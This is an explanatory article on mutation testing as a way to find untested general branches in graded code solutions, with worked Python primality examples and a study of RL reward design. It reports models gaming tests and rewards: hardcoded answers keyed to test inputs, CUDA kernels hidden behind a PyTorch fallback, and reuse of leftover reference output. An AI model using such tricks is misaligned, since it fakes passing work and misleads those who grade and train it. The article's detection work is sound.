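# Mutation testing to expose untested general branches in graded solutions

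## What is an untested general branch, and what does mutation testing do?

Mutation testing measures how thorough a set of software tests is. A tool makes many copies of a program, introduces one small change into each, and runs the tests on every copy. If the tests still pass on a changed copy, they don't check what the change altered. Computer scientists developed the method in the 1970s to help programmers improve the tests for their own code.

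Mutation testing also suits programs that language models write for a grade. Benchmarks score these programs by running tests, and developers of coding models use the same kind of test result as a training reward. A program can get full marks by handling the tested inputs separately from all the others, even if its code for the others is wrong. Breaking that code on purpose and rerunning the tests shows whether any test depends on it.

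### How tests become a grade

A coding task usually comes with a description, some tests and a reference solution, which is a program the task's creators consider correct. The candidate solution is the program a model submits. The grading tests are the tests that determine its score or reward.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, set out the usual arithmetic. A problem has K tests, and each test gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The pass rate r is the sum of those results divided by K, and the standard reward R is all or nothing:

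R = 1 if r = 1, otherwise R = 0.

A candidate that fails one test in fifty therefore gets the same score as one that crashes on the first line. The grading code can be very short. A teaching example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the candidate and the tests into a temporary folder, starts a standard Python test runner, and returns 1.0 if the runner reports success and 0.0 otherwise, including when the run takes longer than three seconds.

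Tasks built from real software projects work the same way on a larger scale. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes taking a merged change from GitHub, splitting it into the fix and its tests, and wrapping the tests in a script that gives a single pass or fail. The script has to fail on the old code and pass once the fix is in. This shows that the tests can distinguish the old code from the reference solution, but it doesn't cover the many other programs a model might submit.

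Some researchers use the pass rate r itself as the reward, so that a nearly correct program gets partial credit. Li and colleagues compared this with the all-or-nothing reward in controlled training runs and found little difference. For their main model, first-attempt success on unseen problems ended at 40.6% with the all-or-nothing reward and 40.9% with the pass rate. They also found that rewarding the pass rate can reinforce programs that overfit the supplied tests. Under either formula, two candidates with the same test results get the same reward, whatever the rest of their code does.

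### Why a full pass does not show that a program is correct

A test suite checks finitely many inputs, but a question such as "is n prime?" has an answer for every whole number. Infinitely many functions can agree on all of the tested inputs and still differ on others.

If a program P matches the intended function f on every input in a finite test set D, a tester would like to infer that P computes f on every possible input. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) point out in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* that, except for trivial classes of programs, whether this inference holds is undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can settle it. The Qwen Team makes a related point with Rice's theorem (1953): no algorithm can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial property of what a program computes.

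No theorem is needed to see how a wrong program passes, though. A lookup table will do it. Suppose the task is to write a primality test, and the grading tests check six values of n: 1, 2, 3, 4, 17 and 25. Here is program A:

```python
from math import isqrt   # whole-number square root

TABLE = {1: False, 2: True, 3: True,
         4: False, 17: True, 25: False}

def is_prime(n):
    if n in TABLE:
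        return TABLE[n]
    for d in range(2, isqrt(n)):
        if n % d == 0:
            return False
    return True
```

And program B:

```python
from math import isqrt

CACHE = {2, 3, 17}

def is_prime(n):
    if n in CACHE:
        return True
    if n < 2:
        return False
    for d in range(2, isqrt(n) + 1):
        if n % d == 0:
            return False
    return True
```

Both programs contain special cases, which are pieces of code that answer particular inputs separately, such as the table in A and the cache in B. The condition that sends an input to a special case is its guard. The guards are `n in TABLE` in A, and `n in CACHE` and `n < 2` in B. The general branch is the code meant to handle every input that no guard catches. In both programs it is the loop and the `return True` after it.

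Python's `range` stops just before its second argument, so B's loop correctly tries every divisor from 2 through the square root of n, rounded down, while A's loop stops one short. For n = 9, A tries only 2, which does not divide 9, and returns True. Between 1 and 100, A gives the wrong answer only for 6, 8, 9, 15, 35 and 49.

All six tests pass on both programs:

| n | Correct answer | Code that answers in A | Code that answers in B |
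|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not prime | table | guard for n below 2 |
| 2 | prime | table | cache |
| 3 | prime | table | cache |
| 4 | not prime | table | general branch |
| 17 | prime | table | cache |
| 25 | not prime | table | general branch |

No test reaches A's loop, so changing what the loop does would leave the grade at six out of six. A's general branch is therefore an unconstrained branch, meaning that its behaviour can change without any grading test failing. Two of the six tests, 4 and 25, reach B's loop, and both pass only if it returns False.

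Both programs have a special case, so its presence doesn't distinguish them. Caches and fast paths are ordinary engineering, and a reviewer who rejected every program with a stored answer would also reject B. Being untested and being wrong are separate faults. A has both, but a program with A's table and B's loop would be correct for every n from 1 upward and just as untested as A.

Benchmark designers try to prevent solutions from passing by using stored answers. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build on their own earlier code, generates the inputs for its optimization tasks at grading time. It checks correctness and speed on different inputs, so a function cannot reuse answers it saved during the first check. Many test suites, however, are fixed lists like the six values above.

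This matters more in verifiable-reward training, which is reinforcement learning where an automatic check, here a test suite, sets the reward. A and B receive the same reward, so training strengthens the habits that produced A as much as those that produced B. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) found wrong fixes of this sort in released training data that had been filtered using test results. One of them checked for the test's random seeds and returned answers from a table.

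### What mutation testing does

Mutation testing goes back to a term paper that Richard Lipton wrote as a student at Carnegie Mellon in 1971. In *A Mutation Carol 2*, Lipton (2022) repeats the legend that his professor, Dave Parnas, thought the idea was either bad or reasonably clever but not worth a doctorate. Researchers usually cite *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) as the founding paper. It offered the method as help for the working programmer. Tim Budd's 1980 doctoral thesis at Yale contained what Lipton describes as the first implementation.

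A mutant is a copy of a program with one deliberate change. Tools make mutants by applying rules called mutation operators. One operator swaps `==` for `!=`, another swaps plus for minus, and another deletes a statement. Offutt and Untch describe the traditional procedure in *Mutation 2000*. The tester first runs the tests on the original program and makes sure its outputs are correct. Then the tool runs the same tests on each mutant. If at least one test fails, the tests have killed the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant survives, and the tester either writes a new test to kill it or concludes that no test could.

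Suppose a shop's pricing code gives a discount when `quantity >= 100`, and a mutation operator changes the condition to `quantity > 100`. Tests that order 5 and 500 items pass on both versions, so the mutant survives. A test that orders exactly 100 items and checks the price kills it.

According to Offutt and Untch, a test kills a mutant only if it reaches the changed statement, the change produces a different internal state on that test's input, and the difference carries through to the output. Orders of 5 and 500 meet the first condition because they run the comparison, but they fail the second. If no test enters a branch, no test meets the first condition for any mutant inside it, so all of those mutants survive.

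Some mutants survive for an innocent reason. An equivalent mutant behaves like the original on every valid input, so no correct test can kill it, and testers leave such mutants out of the count where they can identify them. The mutation score is then

killed mutants ÷ (all valid mutants − equivalent mutants).

If a tool makes 20 valid mutants, two of them equivalent, and the tests kill 15, the score is 15/18, or 83%.

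Published mutation scores do not all use the same denominator. *On the Use of Large Language Models in Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides by all mutants, while *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) divides by only the non-equivalent ones. For general branches, it matters more whether the denominator includes mutants in code that no test runs. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) reports one of its scores as 26.09% with those mutants and 41.38% without them. A search for an unconstrained branch should include them, because leaving them out would remove every mutant in A's loop from the calculation.

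### The two assumptions behind small changes

Mutation testing's founders relied on two assumptions to argue that changing a single operator can reveal much about real bugs, even large and tangled ones.

Mutation testing relies partly on the competent programmer hypothesis. According to the 1978 paper, programmers "create programs that are close to being correct", so the faults worth testing for are mostly small departures from correct code. Budd and colleagues could not infer that a program P is correct just because it passes suitable tests. They drew the weaker conclusion that P is either correct or "pathological", meaning that it was not written by a competent programmer with a good understanding of the task.

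The other assumption, called the coupling effect, is that tests that catch all the simple faults in a program will also catch most of the complex ones, because complex faults are coupled to simple ones.

Coupling can be proved for some narrow classes of program. Budd and colleagues studied decision tables, in which each rule has a "yes", "no" or "don't care" entry for every condition and triggers some actions when its entries match the input. Their mutants change one "don't care" to a yes or a no. With n conditions and m rules there are at most 2nm mutants, so 2nm tests are enough to kill every killable one, although there may be 2^n possible inputs. For 20 conditions and 10 rules, that means 400 tests against about a million inputs. They proved that tests which kill all these mutants also distinguish the program from every non-equivalent table with the same conditions and actions. The proof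 requires each rule to have a distinct set of actions. Without that requirement the result fails, and they give two tables that behave differently yet agree on a test set that kills every killable mutant of the first. A primality test has only two possible outputs, with many routes to each, so it seems closer to the counterexample than to the tables the theorem covers.

For ordinary software, the empirical evidence is stronger for the coupling effect than for the competent programmer hypothesis. In *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis*, Stein, Herbold and colleagues (2021) reviewed several large studies that all found a coupling effect. The results they found on competent programmers were contradictory, with one early study classing about 20% of bugs as simple and another about 85%. In their own experiment, they took 397 real bugs from five Java projects and tried to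 recreate each one by applying chains of mutations to the corrected code. They concluded that the hypothesis seems to hold, but that the usual mutation operators cannot reliably reproduce real bugs, chiefly because they do not add new method calls or blocks of code. The mutation score is also disputed. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* cites work by Papadakis and colleagues showing that the score correlates only weakly with the detection of real faults once the number of tests is held constant.

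The first assumption fits candidate solutions poorly. Someone trying to write a primality test would not produce a table of the six graded answers by mistake, and a model whose reward depends only on the tests is under no pressure to be "close to correct" on other inputs. This seriously weakens a high mutation score as evidence that a candidate is correct.

Finding an unconstrained branch requires much weaker assumptions. If a mutant changes what the general branch computes on some valid input and every grading test still passes, then the tests do not determine what that branch does. This conclusion doesn't depend on the author's competence or on whether small faults are coupled to large ones.

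## How is the check run on a single solution?

To check one candidate solution, a grader needs a parser, a record of which lines each test runs, and the grading tests. Researchers have already built most of this machinery, though for slightly different purposes. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) mutates the reference patches of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, to find gaps in its tests. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad et al., 2026) does the same with reference solutions to short Python exercises.

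In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) come closest to checking candidates. While training a coding agent by reinforcement learning, they mutate the agent's own patch to score the tests that the agent writes for itself. They also run the grading tests on each mutant, but only to discard the mutants that pass, because those may not be wrong. The discarded mutants are the ones that could reveal an unconstrained branch.

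### The procedure

The steps below borrow from all three projects and apply them to a candidate and its grading tests.

1. Run the grading tests on the unchanged candidate. Stop unless every test passes, and note how long the run takes.
2. Parse the candidate into a syntax tree, which is a nested outline of its functions, conditions, loops and return statements. List the conditions that send some inputs to an answer of their own. These are the possible guards, and the code left over is the general branch.
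3. Run the tests again with a line trace, which records the lines that each test executes. Note whether a special case or the general branch answered each test.
4. Make mutants by editing the general branch and nothing else, with one edit per mutant.
5. Run all the grading tests on each mutant, in the same environment and under a fixed time limit.
6. Discard invalid mutants, such as those that do not compile, and runs that broke for reasons unrelated to the edit.
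7. Sort the rest into killed and surviving mutants.
8. Go back to the unchanged candidate, switch off its guards one at a time, and run the tests on each version.

The first step guards against unreliable tests as well as wrong candidates. Running the unchanged program more than once is worthwhile because a test that fails at random looks like a killed mutant. Betka and Wagner (2021), in *Extreme mutation testing in practice*, had to remove some tests of parallel code from a large industrial project before they could trust the results. They then repeated their main runs three times and got the same results each time.

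Finding the guards takes the most judgment. In programs A and B they are plain `if` statements near the top, but a special case can also be in a dictionary lookup with a default value, a caught exception, or a helper function in another file. A condition such as `len(s) == 7 and s[0] == "q"` may look like ordinary logic and match exactly one test. The syntax tree shows which conditions lead to an early return, but not which code the author meant to handle all other inputs.

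The trace narrows this down by showing which tests get past the special cases. None do in A, and only 4 and 25 do in B. Mohsin and colleagues similarly use a line trace to confirm that the agent's test runs the lines its patch changed.

When the guards are still unclear, a grader can mutate a wider region and group the surviving mutants by branch afterwards. This takes more mutants, but the grader doesn't have to find every guard first. Li, Xu and colleagues mutate the whole function around each changed line of a patch. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) likewise limits mutation mainly to the functions that a pull request modified.

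Off-the-shelf tools can get step 4 wrong. mutmut, an open-source mutation tool for Python, by default mutates only functions that the tests call. The tests call `is_prime`, so mutmut would mutate A's loop. If the loop were in a separate function, though, no test would call that function, and mutmut would skip it. An optional setting further restricts mutation to lines that the tests run, and would exclude A's loop in either case.

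### Time-outs and crashes

Most mutants are easy to classify, but time-outs need a rule set before the run starts. A mutant may time out because the edit created an endless loop or because the machine was busy. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016) sets the limit at twice the longest time that any test took on the original code. mutmut allows more time, adding one second to the original duration and multiplying the sum by 15.

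Li, Xu and colleagues discard mutants that time out or hit environment errors. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* does the same, on the grounds that the result "then says nothing about the mutant". Kiele and colleagues count mutants that time out as invalid, along with those that do not compile. When they ran mutmut on the reference solutions of two sets of short Python problems, 37% of its mutants were invalid for HumanEval and 44% for MBPP.

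When a mutant times out, it is better to repeat the run, count a consistent hang as a kill, and discard the mutant only if the results vary. If the unchanged program always finishes in a tenth of a second and the mutant always hangs, some test must have entered the branch. A grader with a time limit would fail that mutant as it would a slow candidate. Discarding every time-out is a cautious choice when auditing a benchmark, but it loses information about a single candidate.

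Mohsin and colleagues give their agent's test credit for catching a mutant only if the test fails on an assertion, which is an explicit comparison between what the program did and what it should have done. A crash doesn't count. When they let crashes count, the agent's first-attempt success on held-out issues fell from 43.0% to 39.6%, and the precision of its tests (the share of patches they accepted that were correct) fell from 41.7% to 33.0%. However, they are training a model to write tests, and if crashes count, a test that checks nothing can still earn credit when a mutant crashes.

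For grading, a crash is a failed test, so the mutant counts as killed. Crashes are still worth recording separately, as *Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (2026) does for mutants that fail with a runtime error, because a crash shows that a test ran the changed code but not that any test would fail on a wrong answer.

The survivors may still include equivalent mutants. To find these among mutants of reference patches, *SWE-ABS* (2026) uses a language model to compare each survivor with the original patch.

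### Removing the whole branch

The most drastic edit is an extreme mutant, which replaces a whole body of code with an error, a constant or nothing. Niedermayr and colleagues introduced the idea for methods, the Java term for functions that belong to a class. They used it to find pseudo-tested methods, meaning those that tests run but whose logic can all be removed without any test failing.

One example is a small class that holds a number, initially zero. Its `add` method increases the number, and its `isEven` method reports whether the number is even. A single test adds 6 and checks that the result is even. This test runs every line of the class, but it would still pass if `add` did nothing, because zero is also even.

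A method that returns a value gets two mutants, each returning a different constant: `true` and `false` for a yes-or-no answer, 0 and 1 for a whole number, or an empty string and "A" for text. Two are used because a single constant could match the expected answer by luck. The method counts as pseudo-tested only if both mutants survive. If only one survives, Betka and Wagner call the method partially tested.

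Pseudo-tested methods are common in ordinary software. Betka and Wagner cite an analysis of 19 open-source projects in which a median of 10.1% of the mutated methods were pseudo-tested. In their own industrial project, which had more than 11,000 tests, they counted 291 among 2,041 methods, or 14%. Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, found some in all 21 Java projects they examined, with shares from 1% to 46%.

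Many of these methods do nothing the project needs to test. Betka and Wagner examined 25 and found that 14, such as methods that write log messages, ran only as a side effect of testing something else. Eight had tests with no assertions, and three had tests that checked some properties and missed others. Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues reviewed 101 pseudo-tested methods with developers, who thought only 30 deserved more tests. All these figures come from established software projects, so they can't be used to predict how often a candidate solution has an unconstrained branch.

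Extreme mutants can expose gaps that smaller edits miss. In jsoup, a Java library for handling web pages, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues found a method with 69 ordinary mutants, all of which crashed the program and were killed by the tests. When they deleted the method's whole body, nothing crashed and every test passed. A grader should therefore try both an error at the start of the branch, to see whether any test reaches it, and constants in place of its result, to see whether any test depends on that result.

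The method-level version is too coarse for special cases, though. If a tool replaces the whole body of A's `is_prime` with `return True`, the tests for 1, 4 and 25 fail. If it uses `return False`, the tests for 2, 3 and 17 fail. A therefore counts as tested, because the mutants removed the table along with the loop. *Descartes* (Vera-Pérez, Monperrus and Baudry, 2018) acknowledges the same limit in its tool for finding pseudo-tested methods. It shows a real method for which the tests killed every extreme mutant but missed a change to one corner case. To find an unconstrained branch, the tool has to replace the general branch and leave the special cases unchanged.

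### Smaller edits

Smaller edits show how closely the tests check a branch that they reach. PIT, a mutation tool for Java, changes `<` to `<=` to move a boundary by one, changes `==` to `!=` to reverse a comparison, and replaces return values with `true`, `false`, zero or an empty value. mutmut adds 1 to whole numbers in the code, which would turn `range(2, ...)` into `range(3, ...)`, and swaps `break` with `continue`.

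Li, Xu and colleagues collected 32 rules of this kind from three Python tools. Some replace a condition with True or False, and others skip a loop or stop it after one pass. The team tried each rule ten times per patch, at a randomly chosen place where it fit.

If an error at the start of the branch survives, these edits normally add nothing, because no test will reach them either. They can still be useful if the error survived because something caught it. A candidate might wrap its general branch in code that turns any error into a default answer, and some tests also catch errors. The trace from step 3 shows whether the tests missed the branch or the error was caught.

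### Mutants from a language model

A language model can also write the mutants after reading the tests. Kiele and colleagues give a model the problem statement, the reference solution and the tests, and ask for one subtle bug that passes all the tests but fails on other valid inputs. Their main prompt tells the model to look for a case the tests miss, plan a minimal change and reason through each test before answering. The best model produced such a bug for 88% of HumanEval problems when given the tests, compared with 12% without them.

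Their prompt also bans "magic numbers". Without that rule, a model could add `if n == 91: return True` to any primality test, and the mutant would survive every test suite that didn't include 91. Li, Xu and colleagues ask for a mutant that looks like a developer's plausible but slightly incorrect fix. Their prompt excludes unconditional returns, which rules out the most obvious extreme mutants.

These mutants are good for finding the next test to write, but less useful for deciding whether a branch is untested, because a capable model can find a survivor even in code that the tests reach. In B, for instance, it could add a step of 3 to the range, so that the loop tries only 2, 5, 8 and so on. The loop would still reject 4 and 25, and all six tests would pass, but 9 would come out as prime. One such survivor wouldn't distinguish B from A, where no test reaches the loop.

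### Six edits to programs A and B

Both programs from the earlier example pass all six tests, so both get through step 1. The table shows what happens when the same six edits are made, one at a time, to the general branch of each.

| Edit to the general branch | Tests that fail in A | Tests that fail in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise an error at its start | none | 4 and 25 |
| 2. Change the final `True` to `False` | none | none |
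| 3. Change `==` to `!=` | none | 4 |
| 4. Start the divisors at 3 | none | 4 |
| 5. Lower the upper bound by one | none | 4 and 25 |
| 6. Raise the upper bound by one | none | none |

All six mutants of A survive, so its mutation score for this branch is 0 out of 6. Raising the loop's upper bound makes A correct for every n from 1 upward, and another mutation makes the loop crash, but neither changes the grade.

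In B, the tests kill four of the six mutants. The tests on 4 and 25 both kill the mutant with the error at the start, which confirms that the tests reach the loop. When the upper bound is lowered, the loop never tries 2 as a divisor of 4 or 5 as a divisor of 25, so both numbers come out as prime.

The other two kills depend on a single test, the one for 4. Starting the loop at 3 leaves no divisors to try for 4, but the loop still finds that 5 divides 25. Replacing `==` with `!=` makes the loop return False as soon as it finds a number that does *not* divide n. Since 2 does not divide 25, this mutant gives the right answer for 25, but for the wrong reason. Without the test for 4, B would be just as correct, but the tests would kill two mutants instead of four.

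The edit to the final `True` survives in B because every tested prime is in the cache. The edit makes the general branch return False for every number, so B would still score six out of six if its entire loop were replaced with `return False`. In Betka and Wagner's terms, the branch is partially tested. Adding 5 to the tests would kill the mutant, since 5 is prime and not in the cache.

The mutant that raises the upper bound survives in B for a different reason. It is equivalent to the original, so it returns the same answer for every n. Its loop tries one extra divisor, the first whole number above the square root of n. For every n that gets past the guards, that divisor is smaller than n, so if it divides n, then n is not prime, and the loop has already found a smaller divisor and returned False.

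B therefore scores 4/6, or 67%, with the equivalent mutant in the count and 4/5, or 80%, without it.

### Switching off the guard

Six surviving mutants show that the grading tests do not depend on A's loop, but B's loop behind the same table would also leave six survivors. A guard-off mutant tests more directly whether the loop is wrong. It makes a guard always false, so inputs that the special case handled go to the general branch instead.

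PIT has an optional edit that does this. It turns `if (a == b)` into `if (false)` so that any `else` block always runs. In A, the edit replaces `n in TABLE` with `False`.

Here a failing test counts against the candidate, because the general branch has given a different answer from the special case on an input where the special case was right. With the six edits above, a failing test counted in the candidate's favor, because it showed that a test depended on the general branch.

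With its table off, A returns True for all six inputs. That is correct for 2, 3 and 17 but wrong for 1, 4 and 25, so three tests fail. The table had been hiding the loop's errors. With B's cache off, 2, 3 and 17 go to the loop, which correctly identifies each as prime. No test fails, so on the tested inputs the cache is only a shortcut.

The result depends on the tested inputs. If the grading tests had contained only 2, 3 and 17, A would also have passed with its table off, because its broken loop gets those three right.

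A failure doesn't prove that the candidate is cheating, either. B has a second guard, `n < 2`, and switching it off makes the test for 1 fail. The loop finds no divisor of 1, so B classifies 1 as prime. But by definition 1 is not prime, and any program that looks for divisors has to treat it separately. This is a true base case, an input that the general method isn't meant to handle. Base cases are common in recursive programs. A factorial function that calls itself on n − 1 needs to stop at 0, and without that guard it continues into the negative numbers until it exceeds Python's recursion limit.

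A slow run can also cause a false alarm. A recursive Fibonacci function may store each result and check the store on every call. Without the store, the function is still correct, but the number of calls grows exponentially, and an input of 90 would run far past any reasonable time limit. A grader should distinguish time-outs from wrong answers and retry the timed-out runs with smaller inputs.

So someone has to look at which inputs fail. A base case usually covers inputs that are special in the problem, such as 0, 1 or an empty list. A's table covers 4 and 25, which have no special role in the definition of a prime. They differ from 9 and 49 only in that they were in the tests.

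If switching off a guard causes no failures, the grader can repeat the six edits on that version. For B with its cache off, the tests kill all six. The three primes now reach the loop, so changing the final `True` makes their tests fail. The formerly equivalent mutant is also killed, because its loop now divides 2 by itself and rejects it. The six tests were strong enough to catch all of these edits to B's loop, but the cache had kept half of the tests from reaching it. A can't be checked this way because it no longer passes step 1 with its table off.

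## What does a surviving mutant prove about the solution?

If a surviving mutant isn't equivalent to the candidate solution, two programs that behave differently have both passed all the grading tests. That doesn't show whether the candidate or the mutant is wrong.

Programs A and B show both possibilities. In A, raising the broken loop's upper bound by one fixes it, so the surviving mutant is correct and the candidate is wrong. In B, the loop is correct, and changing the final `True` to `False` produces a surviving mutant that wrongly classifies 5 as composite.

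### Four conditions for a kill

Offutt and Untch's three conditions for a kill end at the program's output. Later researchers added a fourth, because a test can run a program, get a wrong result and never look at it. Du, Palepu and Jones (2024), in *Ripples of a Mutation*, credit the extended model to Li and Offutt. Its conditions are usually called:

1. Reach: a test runs the changed code.
2. Infect: on that test's input, the change alters the program's state, such as the value of a variable.
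3. Propagate: the altered state affects something the test could observe, such as the returned value.
4. Reveal: the test checks that value and fails.

For a short program, a tester can work out exactly which inputs kill a mutant. *Formal Analysis of Reachability, Infection and Propagation Conditions in Mutation Testing* (2024) does this for a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, A and B. The function stores A as its provisional answer, then replaces it with B if B < A. Suppose a mutant stores B at the start instead. Every input reaches that line. The stored values differ only if A ≠ B, and the difference lasts only if B ≥ A, since otherwise both versions end up storing B. So the mutant dies only on inputs with B > A, and tests that always put the larger number first will miss it.

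In program B, the edit to the final `True` survives because the reach condition fails, as it does for every mutant in A's loop.

Infection fails when the tested inputs are too simple to make the mutant behave differently from the original code. *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a method that compares two collections and is tested only once, with two equal collections. Replacing the whole method with `return true` changes nothing on that test. Mutants that shift a boundary slightly often survive for the same reason. Du and colleagues found that changes such as `<` to `<=` altered the state in 29% of the test runs that reached them, compared with 80% for reversed comparisons such as `==` to `!=`.

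B's test for 25 misses the change from `==` to `!=` because the error doesn't propagate to the output. The loop stops early, but the function still returns False.

Du and colleagues illustrate a failure to reveal with a subscription account. Charging the account for a month should deduct 10 from its balance and make the membership active. The mutant deducts the money and then cancels the membership. The test passes because it checks the balance but not the membership. This is less likely with short functions, whose tests usually compare the whole returned value, but those tests can still miss an error if the function also modifies a list or writes a file.

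In mature software, all of these failures are common. Vera-Pérez and colleagues examined 312 surviving extreme mutants in 15 Java projects, all in methods that some test ran. For 114 of them the program's state never changed, for 115 the state changed but the change never reached the test, and for 83 the change reached the test but no test checked it. Du and colleagues followed about 43,600 mutants with smaller changes through 1.1 million test runs in ten Java projects. They estimate that the existing tests could have killed an average of 41% of the survivors just by checking more of the values already visible to them.

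These proportions come from developers' tests of developers' code, so they may not carry over to candidate solutions. The distinction still applies, because it affects what a full pass shows about a branch. If no test reaches the branch, the pass is no evidence about it. If tests reach the branch and check its output, the branch was at least right on those inputs, even though some mutants survive. If tests reach it but don't check its output, it may be wrong even on the tested inputs.

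### An unconstrained branch can be correct

Suppose a candidate P and its mutant M both pass every grading test but give different answers for some valid input x, and the task has only one correct answer for x. At most one of them is right, and this argument doesn't favor either. The tests don't ensure that P is right on x, because M passed them too. If P is right, its author may have just written good code.

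Sometimes the mistake is in the test. In their earlier study, Vera-Pérez and colleagues found a pseudo-tested method in Apache Commons Codec, a Java library for encoding text. Its only test ran the method on pairs of names that should have matched but never checked the result. When the researchers added the check, it failed on the first pair, which turned out to be wrong. They replaced the pair, and the project's developers accepted the new test.

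A surviving mutant may differ from the reference solution only on inputs for which neither the task description nor the tests define the result, and a candidate's solution can't be wrong on those inputs. This was true of about 11% of the mutants that Kiele and colleagues inspected after even an extended set of tests had missed them.

A branch can be correct or incorrect whether or not the tests constrain it. No finite set of tests can determine a branch's behavior on every input, so "constrained" here means that the tests kill every non-equivalent mutant the grader tried.

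| | General branch is correct | General branch is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | B's loop, once the tests include 5 | A default answer that happens to fit the tests |
| Unconstrained | B's loop with the original six tests | A's loop |

The check is meant to find cases in the bottom right cell, but it also flags cases in the bottom left. For example, it flags Edit 2, the change to B's final `True`, even though the code is correct.

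The case in the top right cell is more worrying because it passes the check. For example, a function meant to count how often the digit 7 appears in a number might count correctly below 100 and return 0 for anything larger. If the grading tests use 7, 77, 250 and 1,000, it passes all four. Raising an error at the start of the general branch, or returning 1 there instead of 0, makes the tests for 250 and 1,000 fail. The tests therefore constrain the branch, but it still gives the wrong answer for 107 and 700.

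In that case, a guard-off mutant would raise suspicion because it would also give 0 for 7 and 77. But some wrong branches pass both checks. One example is the earlier version of B whose loop moves in steps of 3, with 5 added to the grading tests. The tests now kill five of the six edits from the earlier table, and the sixth is equivalent, so the program has a perfect mutation score. With the cache off, 2, 3 and 17 still come out as prime. The program nevertheless classifies 9 as prime.

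### What a flag is worth

A flagged candidate is more likely to be wrong when a larger share of the candidates being checked are wrong. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the check flags 90% of wrong general branches and 20% of correct ones, and a grader runs it on 1,000 candidates that passed all their tests.

| Wrong candidates | Wrong and flagged | Correct but flagged | Share of flags that are right |
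|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 190 | 45 of 235 (19%) |
| 500 | 450 | 100 | 450 of 550 (82%) |

The check is equally accurate in both rows. In the first, though, four flags in five land on correct code, simply because there is so much more of it. If p is the share of candidates that are wrong, the share of flags that are right is

0.9p ÷ (0.9p + 0.2(1 − p)).

A flagged candidate is more likely to be wrong than correct only when p exceeds 2/11, or about 18%.

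Among the unflagged candidates, 5 of 765 (under 1%) are wrong in the first row and 50 of 450 (11%) are wrong in the second, so a clean result in the second row is much weaker evidence that a candidate is correct.

A grader can partly control the 20% by choosing which candidates to flag. Flagging every candidate with a non-equivalent surviving mutant would include B. Flagging a candidate only if an error inserted at the start of its general branch survives would include A but not B, though it would also miss wrong branches that some test enters.

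The grader has less control over p, the share of full passes that are wrong. This share differs from the model's ordinary failure rate because the tests catch most failures. It can climb quickly during training if wrong solutions that pass are the easiest way to earn a reward.

### When the fallback passes the tests

So far, the special case has produced the outputs that the tests check, while the general branch went unchecked. A general fallback can also produce those outputs and leave the special path unchecked.

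Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, encountered this while training models to write GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. Each task gave an operation written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and asked for a faster version in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. A kernel scored 0.3 plus its speedup if it matched PyTorch on random inputs, and 0 otherwise.

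Some models put a broken kernel in a `try` block and PyTorch's own operation in the `except` block. When the kernel failed, the PyTorch operation ran and produced the correct output. A solution that merely copied the PyTorch code ran at 1.0 times the original speed and earned 1.3 points. The team saw these tricks frequently in early experiments with smaller models such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They don't report the `try` trick for the finished model, Kevin-32B, which they trained from the stronger QwQ-32B.

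Baronio and colleagues explain why the habit spread. Their training method measures how many standard deviations each answer's score is from the average for the same task. If one of 16 answers scores and the rest get 0, that answer is nearly four standard deviations above the average. If eight get the same score and the rest get 0, each of the eight is only about one above. When a model is too weak to write a working kernel, the fake may be the only answer that scores, so training reinforces it heavily.

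Random inputs are no help here, because PyTorch gets them all right. Mutation can expose the trick, but the choice of edit matters:

| Edit | Kernel works | Kernel fails and PyTorch answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an error at the start of the kernel path | survives | survives |
| Change the value on the line that returns the kernel's output | killed | survives |
| Raise an error in place of the PyTorch fallback | survives | killed |

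The most obvious extreme mutant is useless because the `except` block catches its error and PyTorch computes the result with or without the mutation. Changing the returned value works because a failed kernel never reaches that line. Removing the fallback is more direct, and as with a guard-off mutant, a failing test then counts against the candidate. Baronio and colleagues used a cruder rule, giving zero reward to any kernel containing `try` or `except`. That suits a narrow task like theirs, but in ordinary software it would penalize a lot of legitimate error handling.

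They also found a case in which the grading code supplied the answer. The benchmark ran the PyTorch version first, and the tested kernel then reused the memory that held the PyTorch output. A kernel that computed only part of the result could pass because the rest was already there. They fixed this by running the tested kernel first.

An untested special path can also be harmless. Vera-Pérez and colleagues describe a Java library with a method that fetches stored results from a cache. When they made the method always return nothing, the library recomputed each result and all the tests passed. The cache only saves time, so the answers were still what the user wanted. In the GPU tasks, however, the goal was the kernel itself, so a correct answer from PyTorch left the work undone. Mutation shows which path produced the answer, but whether that path was allowed depends on the task description.

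### From a survivor to a verdict

To judge the solution itself, a grader needs an input on which the solution and the mutant give different outputs, and a trusted answer for that input.

For a short program, working through the four conditions may be enough to find the input. For larger ones, *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* gives a language model both versions of a function and asks for a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant. Such a test also proves that the mutant isn't equivalent, but several failed attempts prove very little, since the model may have missed the right input.

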